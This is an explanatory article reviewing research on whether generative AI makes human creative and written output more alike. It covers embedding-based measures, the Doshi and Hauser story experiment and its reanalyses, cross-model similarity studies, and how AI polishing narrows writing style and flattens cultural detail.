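# Generative AI and the homogenization of human cultural output

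## What homogenization means and how it is measured

In research on generative AI, homogenization means that the works a group of people produces become more alike. Many people now write with help from a few language models, which are AI systems trained on text to predict and produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The worry is that this help may make their writing more alike, even if it improves each piece. People often also claim that humans are losing influence over their own culture. That claim needs separate evidence, because a culture could lose variety while people fully controlled it, or stay varied while machines made most of it.

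Suppose five people each write a short story set at sea. Working alone, they come up with a mutiny, a drowned village, a ferry cook who cannot swim, a whale that follows a trawler and a dull week on an oil rig. Now suppose each first asks the same AI system for an idea. All five get some version of a lonely lighthouse keeper who finds a message, and build on it. Readers rate the new stories higher because the plots are tidier and the endings work, but the five plots are nearly the same.

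The example is invented, but Doshi and Hauser reported the same mix of higher ratings and greater similarity in a 2024 experiment, and current models do often write about lighthouses. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from models made by four developers, using requests no more specific than "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

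Individual originality is how new a single work seems to a reader, while collective diversity is how much the works in a group differ from one another. If five people write similar stories about a lighthouse, the fifth will seem as new as the first to a reader who has not seen the others. An experiment that asks people to rate one story at a time can therefore find higher scores for every story and miss that the stories have become more alike. Detecting this requires comparing the stories with each other.

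Texts can converge in ideas, as the lighthouse stories do, or in style, such as sentence length, vocabulary and formality. They can also lose culturally specific content, as when a writer from Kerala who would have set the story among monsoon fishermen sets it in a harbour in Maine. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States do culturally grounded writing tasks with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian writers toward Western styles, both in what they wrote about and in how they wrote. A similarity score alone does not show the direction of this convergence. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) instead distinguish between language, perspective and reasoning,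 so their concern extends to what people believe and how they argue.

### Two measures

Most studies of ideas start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The numbers can be treated as coordinates, so each text can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to its position. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

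Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For embeddings a and b it equals (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), the dot product divided by the two lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. To get a figure for a whole group, researchers compute the cosine for every pair of texts and take the mean. Here are two groups of three texts:

| Angles of the texts | Cosines of the three pairs | Mean |
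|---|---|---|
| 0°, 40°, 80° | 0.77, 0.77, 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 30°, 40°, 50° | 0.98, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.97 |

Both groups centre on 40 degrees, so the typical text has not moved and only the spread has shrunk. Some studies instead report distance, which is one minus the cosine (0.43 and 0.03 here). Others compare each text with the average of the remaining texts, which gives 0.67 and 0.98 for the two groups.

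Cosine similarity is useful mainly for comparing groups on the same task with the same embedding model, because a score of 0.8 from one model need not mean the same as 0.8 from another, and text length can also shift the score. A high score does not guarantee that two texts share an idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared cosine scores with labels for the main idea in each answer and found that the scores were only a modest guide to whether two answers expressed the same idea.

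For style, the usual alternative is the variance of a score across texts. Each text gets a number, such as its average sentence length in words, and the variance is the average squared distance of those numbers from their mean. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. If five writers average 8, 12, 17, 22 and 26 words per sentence, the mean is 17 and the SD is about 6.5. If they all use the same assistant and then average 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19, the mean is still 17 but the SD falls to about 1.4. If every writer's average instead rose by five words, the group's style would change but the SD would not, so there would be no homogenization. Variance is easier to interpret than a cosine because it describes the spread of a specific, named trait. But it covers only one trait at a time, and writers can converge in sentence length while their vocabularies diverge.

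### Why a shared model could narrow a group's output

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, with higher probabilities for familiar ones. Developers then train it further, on sample answers and on people's choices between rival answers, so that it responds helpfully to requests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to favour the answer a base model already considers more probable, even when both are equally correct. A system that learned these preferences perfectly would still lean toward convention. The same paper notes that narrowing is not guaranteed, and that some models on some data give answers more varied than their target.

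*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines how much variety later training removes from Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a copy from every stage. The study drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them. Two versions that had gone through the full training kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. On creative writing, the effective number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The wording became more varied as the meaning narrowed, so a count of different words would have suggested that diversity had increased.

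Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that this later training only brings out a habit the model already has. They gave a base model a small set of sample answers that included "Time is a sandwich", then asked it for 100 metaphors about time. Rivers made up 48% of them, and the food comparisons did not take hold. Base models gave varied metaphors when simply asked to complete a sentence. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, to make the text look like an assistant's reply, one of these models compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. An implausible metaphor did take hold after five to seven copies, so their conclusion that later training cannot introduce a new favourite holds only for fewer copies. They also tested this on only one model and five topics.

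Frequency in the training data does not fully explain the repetition either. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often in the generated stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected as in contemporary novels. Yet of the 78,958 stories they identified in Olmo 3's later training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words that recur most in the generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving harmless subjects such as lighthouses, but they have not tested this.

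How much a model with a narrow range of output affects a culture depends on how many people use it. By July 2025, ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to figures cited in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the messages were for writing or practical guidance, which includes help with creative ideas. If rival companies' models gave different answers, spreading users among them would restore some variety.

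### How alike the models' answers are

Wenger and Kenett (2026) make the most direct comparison between models and people in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, according to their 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*. In the Alternative Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an ordinary object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they write a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept seven models, each from a different developer.

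| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Mean distance between answers: models | Mean distance between answers: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, but as a group they were much more alike, by 1.4 to 2.2 SD. The gap narrowed but remained when Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to remove differences in phrasing (distances of 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for the people). An instruction to be as bold and original as possible, with the promise of a $200 reward, raised the models' distance on Alternative Uses from 0.459 to 0.576 but did not close the gap. Five of Meta's Llama models were on average hardly closer to one another than models from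 unrelated companies (0.441 against 0.445). On this evidence, switching providers adds very little variety.

Seven models make only 21 pairs, but the gap is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The 102 people also had different life experiences to draw on, while every model got the same one-line instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't show how varied the models' answers might be if each were given a different character to play.

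In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used requests that real users had typed instead of psychological tests. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Answers from the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, had an average similarity of 0.81, and their advertisements for phone cases shared whole phrases. Two Qwen models, from the same Chinese developer, wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

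These figures are less striking when compared with a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe those pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Most random pairs answer different questions, and any two sensible replies to the same question will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models, looking only at pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. The original rate is still two to three times this baseline, but much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question.

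More importantly, Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but nobody knows how many would do so if asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers, then set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Some evidence suggests that the models are becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on Alternative Uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the queries that Jiang and colleagues used. Longer lists from newer models could account for some of the larger drop, because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control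 for length.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, for metaphors about experiences such as the most boring class they had ever taken. They then had three model families answer the same questions in the role of each participant, given that person's age, education, native language, politics and other details. Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, and the best reached 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Raising the randomness of the output increased diversity up to a point. At the highest setting, one model's answers varied more, but about one word in seven was gibberish. The experiment tested only one short format, and Dong and Yakura did not preregister the simulations. Even so, the result addresses the complaint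 about identical instructions fairly well.

None of this by itself shows that people's work converges, because writers can reject or rework a suggestion, ask for something stranger, or supply the idea and leave only the wording to the model. In the human half of the same experiment, the effect depended on how people used AI. Some participants saw five AI-written metaphors before composing their own. Among native speakers, the average similarity of a metaphor to the rest of the pool rose from 0.421 without AI to 0.457 in this group. Others wrote their own metaphor first and got help from the same model only with the sentence explaining it. Their metaphors scored 0.426, which Dong and Yakura could not distinguish from the score without AI. When the researchers embedded the explanations along with the metaphors, the second group's texts did become more similar, which suggests that these writers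 had kept their own ideas but converged in how they expressed them.

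## The short-story experiment of Doshi and Hauser

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in which AI supplies an idea and a person writes the story. Doshi and Hauser recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and did not require writing experience. Each participant first took the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated words, and then wrote a story of exactly eight sentences for readers aged about 15 to 24. Each was randomly assigned to write about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. Participants were also randomly split into three groups: 95 wrote without AI, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4 (OpenAI's latest model at the time), and 98 could request up to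 five.

The model generated every idea from a fixed prompt. The prompt for the sea stories was for "a three-sentence summary of a story about an adventure on the open seas", and only the setting changed for the other topics. Writers could not edit the prompt, reply to the model or paste its text into their story. Using the model was optional, but 82 of the 100 writers in one group and 93 of the 98 in the other asked for at least one idea. Doshi and Hauser compared whole groups, including the writers who never asked, so that differences between those who chose to use the model and those who didn't could not bias the result.

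Another 600 people read six stories each, without knowing that some of the writers had received help. This produced 3,519 usable evaluations, about 12 per story. The readers used nine-point scales to score each story's novelty (how novel, original and rare it was) and usefulness (how well it suited its audience and how likely it was to become a book).

| | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
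| Novelty (1 to 9) | 3.85 | 4.06 (+5.4%) | 4.16 (+8.1%) |
| Usefulness (1 to 9) | 5.02 | 5.21 (+3.7%) | 5.48 (+9.0%) |
| Similarity to the other stories in the condition (0 to 100) | 89.96 | 90.83 (+0.871) | 90.68 (+0.718) |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0 to 100) | 82.85 | 87.14 (+5.2%) | 86.96 (+5.0%) |

The gains in ratings were between a fifth and a half of a point and went mostly to writers who scored low on the word test. With access to up to five AI ideas, these writers' stories gained 10.7% in novelty and 11.5% in usefulness, which put them level with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed. Readers also enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more and found more surprising twists in them, but did not find them funnier. Writers with access to AI rated their own stories no higher than the other writers did.

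To measure collective diversity, Doshi and Hauser took the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the others in its condition, then multiplied it by 100. The rises of 0.871 and 0.718 points equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which was 8.10 points. Some later papers, including *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), misreport 10.7% and 8.9% as the percentage increases in similarity, which were actually about 1.0% and 0.8%.

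Standard deviations give a better sense of the effect's size than either of these figures. The span depends on the two most extreme stories out of 95, and a percentage of 89.96 is measured from zero, though no story scores anywhere near zero. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, put the effect of one AI idea at 0.56 standard deviations of the unaided stories' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story in the one-idea group was closer to its group's centre than about 71% of the unaided stories were to theirs. The effect of five ideas was slightly smaller, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rank.

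The probable cause is anchoring, meaning that writers stayed close to the idea they were shown. Doshi and Hauser compared each assisted story with the first idea its writer received, and each unaided story with a random AI idea on the same topic. Stories in the two AI groups were about 5% closer to the ideas. The 23 people who declined an idea scored 82.89, almost the same as writers without access, while the 175 who accepted one scored 87.59. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but writers chose whether to accept an idea, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

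Anchoring alone would not make a group's stories converge, because writers who each stuck to a different idea would still write different stories. The ideas must therefore have been alike as well. When Wan and Kalman ran the original prompt for the different-planet topic 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 90.99 to one another.

### The social dilemma

Doshi and Hauser see the beginnings of a social dilemma in these results. Writers who learn that AI-inspired stories get better ratings have a reason to use AI again, whatever other writers do. As the practice spreads, published stories become more alike. A writer who gave up AI to preserve variety would lose the higher ratings and add little variety. Doshi and Hauser compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture, but together they ruin it.

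The experiment showed that stories written with AI ideas were rated better and were more similar to each other, but it did not show how writers would respond to the resulting incentives. Writers could not tell that AI had improved their work, so they would need to learn this from readers or publishers. When Doshi and Hauser revealed which writers had had access to AI, readers credited those writers with less ownership of their stories, by 25.4% in the one-idea group and 31.0% in the five-idea group.

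A bigger gap in the argument is that each reader saw only six stories, two on each topic, which is too few to get tired of a recurring plot. If readers did tire of it, the advantage of using AI would shrink as more people used it, and a writer with a stranger idea would stand out. The dilemma exists only if AI still benefits individual writers once its use is widespread, and an experiment with a single round of writing cannot show whether it does.

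The same conflict appeared in Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment. Its 351 evaluators gave higher creativity ratings to writers who had seen AI-written metaphors, but those writers' metaphors had also become more alike. Non-native English speakers who worked with the AI in their own language were an exception, as their ratings and the variety of their metaphors both held up. However, only 84 people chose to work that way, and Dong and Yakura treat the evidence on variety as suggestive.

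### Testing the similarity result

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. A three-sentence idea supplies a large part of an eight-sentence story and would probably matter less in a novel. Professional writers might be quicker to discard a stock plot. Real users also tell a chatbot what they want, whereas all the AI ideas here came from the same request, which probably exaggerated the convergence. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models would not necessarily reduce the convergence, since Patel and colleagues found that different providers' answers have become more similar since 2023.

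Writers with access to AI could still produce odd stories. One of the highest-rated stories for novelty in the one-idea group was about Gwoimpy, a land dolphin who machine-guns the animals that laugh at his walk. A few stories can be eccentric even when the stories are more alike overall.

Doshi and Hauser's similarity result does not depend on the embedding model they used. Liu and Shu, in a paper mainly about online forums, recomputed it from the original 293 stories with three other models. One AI idea increased similarity by 0.29 to 0.50 SD on Doshi and Hauser's own measure, and by 0.58 to 1.03 SD on the average similarity of all pairs of stories.

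The result depends on how researchers process the embeddings. Embeddings of unrelated texts often share a large common component, which raises all the similarity scores. A standard remedy is to subtract the average embedding from each text's embedding, known as centring, then rescale each result to the same length. When Liu and Shu did this, the effect reversed under all three models, by 0.23 to 0.39 SD, so that the unaided stories looked more alike than the AI-assisted ones.

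They regard the reversal as an artifact of the rescaling, which discards each story's distance from the average story and keeps only its direction. On a map centred on the average story, for example, two AI-assisted stories might lie one kilometre from the centre, one to the east and one to the north, while two unaided stories lie ten kilometres from it, one to the east and one to the north-east. The assisted stories are 1.4 kilometres apart and the unaided ones 7.7. After rescaling, the assisted stories look more different than the unaided ones, because they are at a right angle (a cosine of 0) and the unaided ones are at 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.71).

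This problem arises with the real stories because the AI-assisted ones lay closer to the overall average, so rescaling magnified small differences between them. They lay closer partly because two thirds of all the stories came from the AI groups. Liu and Shu then measured each story's squared distance from the centre of its own group. Centring cannot change this distance, and the measure involves no rescaling afterwards. With this measure, the effect reappeared at 0.29 to 0.52 SD.

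This explanation is convincing, because homogenization means that stories lie close together, and the rescaled measure discards that information. Length is a harder problem, because the AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer and some embedding models give longer texts higher similarity scores. With length held constant, the effect under one of the three models was 0.21 SD, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

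### How far the result generalizes

Two teams have pooled the results of experiments like this one, with quite different estimates. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies of AI and creative work. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 SD more creative than the work of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 SD less diverse. The diversity estimate comes from six comparisons in four studies, and two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser. The six results vary far more than chance would explain, and without one outlier the estimate drops to 0.66 SD.

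De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, analyzed 61 effect sizes on diversity from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect. The conference version of their review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives it as 0.334 SD, less than half the earlier estimate. Theirs is the better guide because it draws on nearly five times as many studies. An effect of that size would make the average AI-assisted piece more typical than about 63% of unaided ones, a difference that someone reading a handful of pieces would hardly notice.

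The effect also depends on the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when people generated ideas within constraints, such as ways to improve public transport, than in open-ended tests such as listing uses for a paperclip. A narrow question may leave people more dependent on the model's most predictable suggestions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the two researchers also found a small loss of diversity outside the laboratory, when they compared work such as essays and visual art from before and after AI tools became common. In a few studies, people's ideas stayed more alike even after they stopped using AI. Both findings rest on small sets of studies, and other changes over the same years could explain the before-and-after difference.

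### Changing the set-up

If writers converge because they receive similar ideas, giving them varied ideas should prevent it. Wan and Kalman tested this by having GPT-4o write 300 plots in the role of ten invented characters, such as Carlos from the Caribbean, who loves comedy and technology. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.93, compared with 90.99 for plots from the original prompt. People given access to the characters' plots wrote stories that were collectively as varied as those of people writing alone. There was some evidence of greater variety among those who saw a single plot.

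The sample was small, so a modest loss of diversity could have gone undetected. The characters may not fully explain the more varied plots, because Wan and Kalman used the older GPT-4 for the original prompt and requested each character's plots in one batch, which lets a model avoid repeating itself. Their result still suggests that the convergence in the original experiment came partly from a design choice.

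Using several chatbots might have a similar effect. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write short essays alone, with one chatbot (GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with both at once in different roles. For a creative essay, for example, one chatbot commented on imagination and the other on structure. The average similarity of the ideas in the essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one chatbot and 0.737 with two. The essays improved by 0.33 points on a five-point scale with one chatbot and by 0.23 with two.

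Essays written with the pair of assistants thus showed no detectable loss of diversity. But the direct comparison between two assistants and one was not statistically significant (p = 0.065), and only 247 of the 419 recruits produced usable essays. Kumar and colleagues also changed both the number of models and their roles at the same time. The roles are the more likely explanation, because Wenger and Kenett found that rival companies' models give similar answers. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one.

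Doshi and Hauser's writers had no financial reason to be original. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave some writers one, and let people converse freely with GPT-5 mini instead of giving them a fixed idea. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories after a few minutes of planning without AI. In another, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group competed for bonuses for the most original entries, and the other half could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality.

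The effect persisted when people conversed freely with the AI. Using seven embedding models, Jo and Raghavan found that AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons. However, people undid much of the convergence themselves. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the versions people submitted.

Rewarding originality increased diversity further, but the effect was clear only for the sales pitches, where AI users competing on originality wrote more varied texts as measured by six of the seven embedding models. For the stories, most of the differences were in the same direction but not significant. The reward did not bring AI users up to the diversity of people writing alone in either trial. Those rewarded for originality kept using the AI but copied less from it. In the typical pitch, 67% of three-word sequences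 came from the AI, compared with 87% under the quality reward. Technical quality fell somewhat. The comparison cannot separate the effect of rewarding originality from that of competition, since only the originality group competed for scarce prizes, and competition alone might make people try harder to differ.

The social dilemma depends on writers gaining from better ratings and losing nothing by resembling each other. Editors or prize juries that reward difference give writers a reason to avoid that resemblance, and the people in these trials responded to that incentive.

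The remaining question is which part of the work people should keep. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain in which one contributor planned, another wrote, and others reviewed and revised the text twice. Chains made up entirely of people scored 0.53 on diversity (one minus the average similarity) and 4.35 out of 7 on creativity. Chains run entirely by GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.19 and 5.10. Li and colleagues then gave people a single role in an otherwise automated chain and measured the diversity of the final stories:

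| Role given to people | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.278 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Human revisers worked last, so no AI could smooth over their changes, but their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, at 4.54. Stories planned by humans had creativity ratings close to those of the all-AI chains. The first drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had planned or written them, but the later AI revisions removed more of the variety when the person had only done the writing. This may be because the AI revisers mostly reworded and elaborated the drafts, so a person's plot survived, while human writers had started from an AI's plan.

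Human reviewers made almost no difference to diversity because the AI revisers made little use of their advice. The sample was small, with six chains for each of four story prompts, and the four roles showed no statistically significant differences in creativity. Their ranking on diversity is clearer, and the advantage of planning over drafting fits Dong and Yakura's result for people who supplied their own metaphors.

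## Convergence in writing style

Many people use AI only to polish what they have already written, so their prose may become more alike even if their ideas stay different. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for this effect in more than 880,000 texts.

The observational part of the study used 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in reply to prompts, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. The texts date from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end in November 2023. The researchers scored each text on five features of what they call writing complexity. Four concern vocabulary: how often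 words repeat, how unpredictable the word choice is, how many words appear only once, and the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total). The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of each feature across texts and averaged the five variances.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variance trended downward in all three sources. It had already been falling in the arXiv abstracts, but it then fell nearly three times as fast. Only the news articles showed an immediate drop, and their later downward trend was barely significant (p = 0.049). Average scores on the five features rose over the same period, so the typical text became more complex while texts differed less from one another.

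Many things changed after November 2022, so Sourati and colleagues also tested whether AI use predicted the decline in variance. They estimated each month's share of AI-written texts with Binoculars, a detector that looks for unusually predictable wording. They then ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding the AI share from earlier months improves a forecast based only on the variance in those months. Adding the AI share improved the forecast for arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002) but not for the news (p = 0.114).

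Despite its name, the test cannot establish cause. A positive result means that past AI use helps predict later variance, even after accounting for past variance. This would happen if AI made writing more uniform, but a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, a forum might attract newcomers who adopt AI early and whose own writing later conforms to the forum's conventions. The test also ignores effects within the same month, although an AI-written story narrows the range of styles as soon as someone posts it. A delayed effect would need a different mechanism, perhaps people imitating the AI prose they read.

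The Reddit result is also fragile, because the model used 20 earlier months of both series to explain only about 60 monthly values. The news data covered even fewer months, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The null result for news is therefore weak support for Sourati and colleagues' suggestion that editorial standards may have protected the articles.

### What polishing removes

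The rewriting experiment gives better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 texts from Reddit and 1,000 from arXiv, all older than ChatGPT. The main comparison used two plain instructions, one to rephrase the text and one to improve its syntax and grammar. Variance fell significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, source and instruction. A change in who was writing could not explain this result, because the experiment compared two versions of the same texts.

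The variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045 (a fall of about 30% in the standard deviation). It rose in one case, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the arXiv abstracts. In other kinds of text, variance fell in every test on speeches from the US Congress, but GPT-3.5 left it practically unchanged in students' stream-of-consciousness essays when given the same two instructions.

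Differences in style also carry clues about the writer. To test how polishing affects these clues, the researchers trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from their original texts, then applied them to the polished versions. They report accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall. For the label "extravert", precision is the share of writers given that label who are extraverts, and recall is the share of all extraverts who were given it. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The reported score is an average over the possible labels.

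| Trait | F1 on originals | F1 on polished texts | F1 from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

Polishing lowered the classifiers' scores by an average of about six points (0.06). The classifiers were not much better than guessing to begin with, so the drop removed more than a third of their advantage over guessing for gender and about 85% of it for age.

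However, the classifiers were trained only on unpolished prose. A classifier trained on polished texts might find other clues, so the experiment shows that the original classifiers' clues became less reliable, but not how much information about the author survives. Some of the losses are also small. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use counts as lost because it was no longer statistically significant, but it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

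After polishing, the classifiers' errors also skewed toward labeling authors as older, male or Democratic, and as having stronger moral concerns but less empathy. The shifts toward Democrats and older authors were the largest. The data on party, age and gender came from speeches in Congress, so it is uncertain whether polishing an ordinary person's emails would have the same effect.

### Newer models and changes of meaning

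All three rewriting models are now old. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, which are newer but no longer the latest. The study used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The models received the same drafts and comments, so each model's edit could be compared with the student's own revision.

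Students' revisions moved their essays a short way in embedding space, in various directions. Language models moved the essays further and in a common direction, into a region that contained no human essays. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, which made the essays less personal.

Some evidence also suggests that models' own prose has become less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer models trained to follow instructions use a narrower range of grammar, and especially of vocabulary, than older models without that training. Because the two groups differ in both age and training, the comparison does not show whether today's assistants write less varied prose than those of 2023.

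The two editing studies seem to disagree about whether models preserve meaning when they edit. Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of polished texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals, and when four of them rated 20 pairs for similarity of content, the scores averaged 2.97 out of 3. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change the meaning even when asked only to fix grammar. In one essay, a student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed this reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

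That reversal would barely change an embedding of the whole essay. But a change of tone can also shift an embedding, so the large shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues found do not show how often a conclusion changed. The most plausible reading of both studies is that editing usually preserves the subject and most of the content but sometimes changes the point.

How people use AI matters too. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had it generate much of the text, the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. These heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those of the group without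 access. But participants chose how heavily to rely on the model, and those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

### Indian and American writers

If a shared assistant pulls everyone toward one style, the people whose own style is furthest from it would lose the most. Agarwal and colleagues examined this possibility in an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

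Agarwal and colleagues found that the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when both wrote without AI and 0.54 when both used it, a difference of 0.44 SD. To see which group's writing had changed more, they compared writers with AI in one country to writers without it in the other. AI brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 SD, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12 SD. Both effects are small, and the evidence that Indian writing shifted more depends on the difference between them.

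A second test also suggests that AI made Indian and American writing more alike. The researchers trained one classifier on the unaided texts and another on the assisted ones, which avoids the problem with Sourati and colleagues' classifiers. Accuracy in telling Indian from American writers fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, which mention no food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that the change went beyond the choice of subject, though there were only 118 emails. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the change, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

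The clearest examples come from the texts about Indian customs. Describing Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, one person without AI wrote about family worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the honouring of cows. A writer using AI suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and gifts, and called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth". An unaided writer described making chicken biryani, a spiced rice dish, in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A writer with AI suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The assisted texts contain nothing false, but they could describe almost any festival or Indian dish.

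AI's effect on choice of subject was less clear. Three Indians who used AI named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none who wrote without it. Indians who used AI were also less likely to choose an Indian public figure (44% versus 54%), but the two groups had only 36 and 24 people.

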